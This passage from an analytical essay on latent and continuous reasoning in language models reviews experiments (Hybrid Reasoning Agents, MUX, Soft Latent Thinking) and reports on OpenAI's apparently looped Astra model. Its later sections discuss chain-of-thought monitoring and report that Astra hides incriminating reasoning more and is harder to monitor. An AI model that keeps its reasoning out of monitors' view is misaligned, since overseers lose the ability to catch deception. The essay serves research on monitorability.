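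Feedback can also add serial computation while the model reads a prompt. In an ordinary 64-layer model, information from a 500-token question passes through at most 64 layers before the answer begins. With exact feedback at every token, it could pass through 32,000. Feedback adds no such depth during generation, because an ordinary model also starts a new pass from each token it has chosen. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), which also merges each token with the state before it, everything the model reads updates the state, including text from users and tools, even though only the model's own replies count towards the fine-tuning loss. If Recycler does the same, some of its gain in mathematics could come from this extra depth rather than from passing more information between steps.

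Recycler keeps the token, so it tests adding a continuous channel, not replacing the discrete one. The chosen token still provides a clean embedding at each step and the randomness that makes repeated attempts differ. The results therefore support one half of the flexibility conjecture, that a token alone is too narrow. They provide little evidence about the other half, because the useful part of $h_t$ might be ordinary information, such as the fact that "east" was a close second to "north".

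### Rounding a trained model's thoughts to words

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, ran an experiment that gets closer to this second half. They built agents, models that work through a task by calling tools such as a Python interpreter and a search engine, from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The agent writes ordinary text until it produces a marker that opens latent mode. It then feeds back its last hidden state through a small network called HybridLink:

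$$u_{t+1} = h_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t)$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Latent mode ends when the vector comes closer to the embedding of a closing marker than to that of any other token.

The link is first trained on written solutions in which some steps are assigned to latent mode. It learns to reproduce the embedding of the word at each position in those steps. The whole model is then trained using two passes, which avoids running one pass per thought. In the first pass, the model reads the original solution and produces a vector for every latent position. In the second, it reads the solution again with those vectors in place of the words. Reinforcement learning comes last, with the link held fixed.

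With the finished agents, Zou, Qi and colleagues changed what entered the model during latent mode and measured accuracy on MATH-500, in per cent:

| Input during latent mode | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| The nearest token embedding to each vector | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| Own vectors in shuffled order | 73.2 | 76.4 |
| Own vectors with noise half their length | 72.6 | 75.0 |
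| One average vector throughout | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Vectors from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |
| Random token embeddings | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| Latent mode blocked, text only | 80.4 | 78.8 |

Unlike the chess model that Kshirsagar studied, these agents clearly use their thought vectors. Replacing those vectors with an average vector lowers performance by about 30 points, and replacing them with vectors from another problem lowers it even more.

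But replacing each thought with a single existing token lowers the score by only one or two points. Scores on the mathematics tests typically varied by more than that between runs, by roughly three points. Retraining the agents to work with the replacement tokens would probably have reduced the loss further, but Zou, Qi and colleagues did not do this. So anything these thoughts contain beyond one token per step makes little difference on MATH-500.

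This is unsurprising because the link was trained to imitate word embeddings, and each vector differs from the nearest one by only about 20% of its length. Zou, Qi and colleagues present this closeness as an advantage because it lets people read the thoughts as words, but it also makes the thoughts poor evidence for wordless reasoning. A model whose vectors were less constrained might lose more from rounding them to word embeddings. Nobody seems to have tried the same replacement on a model like Recycler.

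The agents did outperform text-only agents trained with GRPO. At 14 billion parameters, the gain was 0.8 points on MATH-500 and 2.5 and 3.3 points on two years of the AIME. The gain was much larger on tasks that need tools. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, the 8-billion-parameter agent scored 43.7%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO and 38.8% for ARPO, a stronger text-based method. Part of this lead depends on a reward for using both tools in one attempt. Without that reward, the agent scored 38.8%, the same as ARPO. On WebWalker, which tests finding information on websites, the agent scored 41.0% even without the reward, compared with 32.0% for ARPO, so the reward doesn't explain all of the agent's advantage.

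The agents were also 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast, mostly because they took fewer steps. The 8-billion-parameter agent, for example, took about 1,100 steps per problem instead of 2,300. A latent step can't take much less computation than a text step, because it still needs a full pass through the layers, and checking for the closing marker means comparing the vector with every token embedding, which takes about as much arithmetic as scoring the vocabulary. Training matched each thought to one word rather than several, so the agents probably learned to reason more briefly, which a text-only agent could also learn.

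### Several words per step

*MUX* does build its thoughts to replace several words. For a span of written reasoning $r^1, \dots, r^S$, the mixture that a thought learns to match is

$$\text{mux}(r) = \sum_{j=1}^{S} \alpha_j\, \text{onehot}(r^j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}$$

Here $\text{onehot}(r^j)$ is a list with a one for token $r^j$ and a zero for every other token in the vocabulary. The weights $w_j$ encode the order of the tokens. For example, suppose the span is "3 + 3 = 6" and each weight is half the one before. The five positions then get 51.6%, 25.8%, 12.9%, 6.5% and 3.2%. The token "3" has a total weight of 64.5%, which only the first and third positions add up to, so the mixture shows where both copies belong. With equal weights, "3" would have 40%, which any two positions add up to. The paper proves that every span can be recovered if and only if no two different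 sets of positions have the same total weight.

During training, the model applies its scoring table to each thought and learns to match the mixture. When it answers a question, it skips this step and feeds back the hidden state itself.

The guarantee applies only to the target, not to the model's output. If the weights halve with each token, the twentieth token of a span gets about a millionth of the total weight. Getting that token wrong barely changes the training loss, and a small error elsewhere in the mixture would hide the token's contribution. The method therefore suits short spans, such as single equations, much better than long sentences.

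*MUX* was the most accurate latent method in all 32 combinations of two training sets, four language models and four arithmetic tests. The gain is unlikely to come from results that words can't express, since the training target is a compressed sequence of words. It comes from better supervision, and the method saves computation by using fewer passes. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that latent thoughts work best when training makes them preserve the written steps. *MUX* also contains a proof that such mixtures can search in parallel, with one thought per round, but this again means holding several ordinary items at once.

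In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) present Soft Latent Thinking, which works like soft tokens but replaces the vocabulary with a shorter list of learned vectors. The vectors start as the embeddings of common tokens, and reinforcement learning can then change them freely. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the list has 12,288 entries instead of about 150,000.

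The obvious comparison is with *SofT-GRPO*, which uses the same training objective but mixes ordinary token embeddings. Averages over five mathematics tests, in per cent, were:

| Method | 1.5B, pass@1 | 1.5B, pass@32 | Llama 3B, pass@1 | Llama 3B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, GRPO | 61.3 | 82.4 | 32.6 | 55.3 |
| Mixtures of tokens, *SofT-GRPO* | 61.4 | 85.2 | 32.8 | 57.1 |
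| Mixtures of learned vectors | 57.3 | 86.2 | 26.6 | 60.7 |

On a single attempt, Koriagin and colleagues' method is four to six points behind both alternatives, although they claim an improvement at every number of attempts. It is ahead only at 32 attempts, and nearly all of its lead over *SofT-GRPO* on the Llama model comes from six problems on two small tests. If being tied to words had limited these models, freeing the vectors should have raised accuracy on a single attempt, but it mostly made the attempts more varied. The method also shortens the list of vectors, which could have lowered accuracy by itself, so these results don't isolate the effect of freeing them.

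Soft Latent Thinking slightly reduces the computation in each step. Scoring 150,000 tokens with vectors of 1,536 numbers takes about 230 million multiplications, while the new list takes about 38 million, including the conversion back to an input vector. That saves roughly an eighth of the work in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But the model also used about 15% more steps than one trained with GRPO to write out its reasoning, which cancels the saving. Scoring the vocabulary is only about 2% of the work in a model like QwQ-32B, so the possible saving is even smaller in larger models.

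### What is known about Astra

The best-known case of continuous computation in a commercial product is still unconfirmed. At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, and would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Hashim's *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the technique was recurrent depth, and the source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development.

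OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Kahn adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but points out that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

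Official documents since then have not settled whether Astra is looped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a reasoning model that, like its predecessors, can produce a long chain of thought before it answers. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a written chain. On 5 December, a post by draganover on the discussion site LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), still described Astra as only "reportedly" looped.

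Even if the report is right, Astra still relies on written reasoning, though looping may let it write less. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, then by Pachocki's figure a vector in Astra could pass through at most 200 layers before the model had to choose a token. Any longer calculation would have to go through the text, where a chain of 1,000 tokens would extend the limit to 200,000 layers in a row.

Recycler has no such limit because its hidden state passes from one position to the next without first becoming a token. The longest calculation it can do without writing out the steps therefore grows with every token it produces. A model like this can write out a full chain of thought and still do much more of its reasoning outside the text than a looped model like the one described in the reports.

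It is also unclear whether looped models use their loops to reason without words. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, from scratch on 800 billion tokens of text. They say the approach can capture kinds of reasoning "that are not easily represented in words". *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for hidden steps in Huginn by tracking how highly it ranked intermediate and final answers from loop to loop. If the model worked through a problem in stages, the intermediate answer should rise before the final one, but the paper found little sign of this. However, the method translates hidden states into words, so it could miss the kind of reasoning that Geiping and colleagues describe.

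### The cost to readability

Astra raised alarm about safety because developers read chains of thought to catch models that plan to deceive or break rules, and a model that needs to write less gives them less to read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this monitoring imperfect but promising, warn that it may be fragile, and ask developers to consider it when making design decisions. Kahn reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

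OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This doesn't show that looping is the cause. Pachocki had predicted that monitoring would get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture, and OpenAI's November study identifies several. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write.

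These results also make it harder to identify a benefit from continuous steps, because a model that solves harder problems without writing out its reasoning may just be better trained.

### What adoption can show

If OpenAI does use looping in Astra, that is good evidence that looping can work at the largest scale and that the company considers it worthwhile, but weak evidence about why. Raschka attributes Astra's success mainly to better training recipes and data. Looping could also be worthwhile without improving accuracy, because a looped model needs less memory for its weights than an equally deep model without loops. To show that looping caused an improvement, OpenAI would have to train a second Astra without loops, using the same data and the same amount of computation. That comparison would still not test the effect of feeding vectors from one step to the next.

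The absence of continuous thoughts from most products is equally weak evidence about whether vectors can hold something useful that words cannot, because other reasons could explain it. Zou, Qi and colleagues had to extend existing software to run their agents, because current systems for serving language models do not support switching between text and vectors over several turns. *MUX* attributes the slow adoption of latent reasoning partly to how hard it is to train. A company might also decide that a modest gain isn't worth losing a readable chain of thought.
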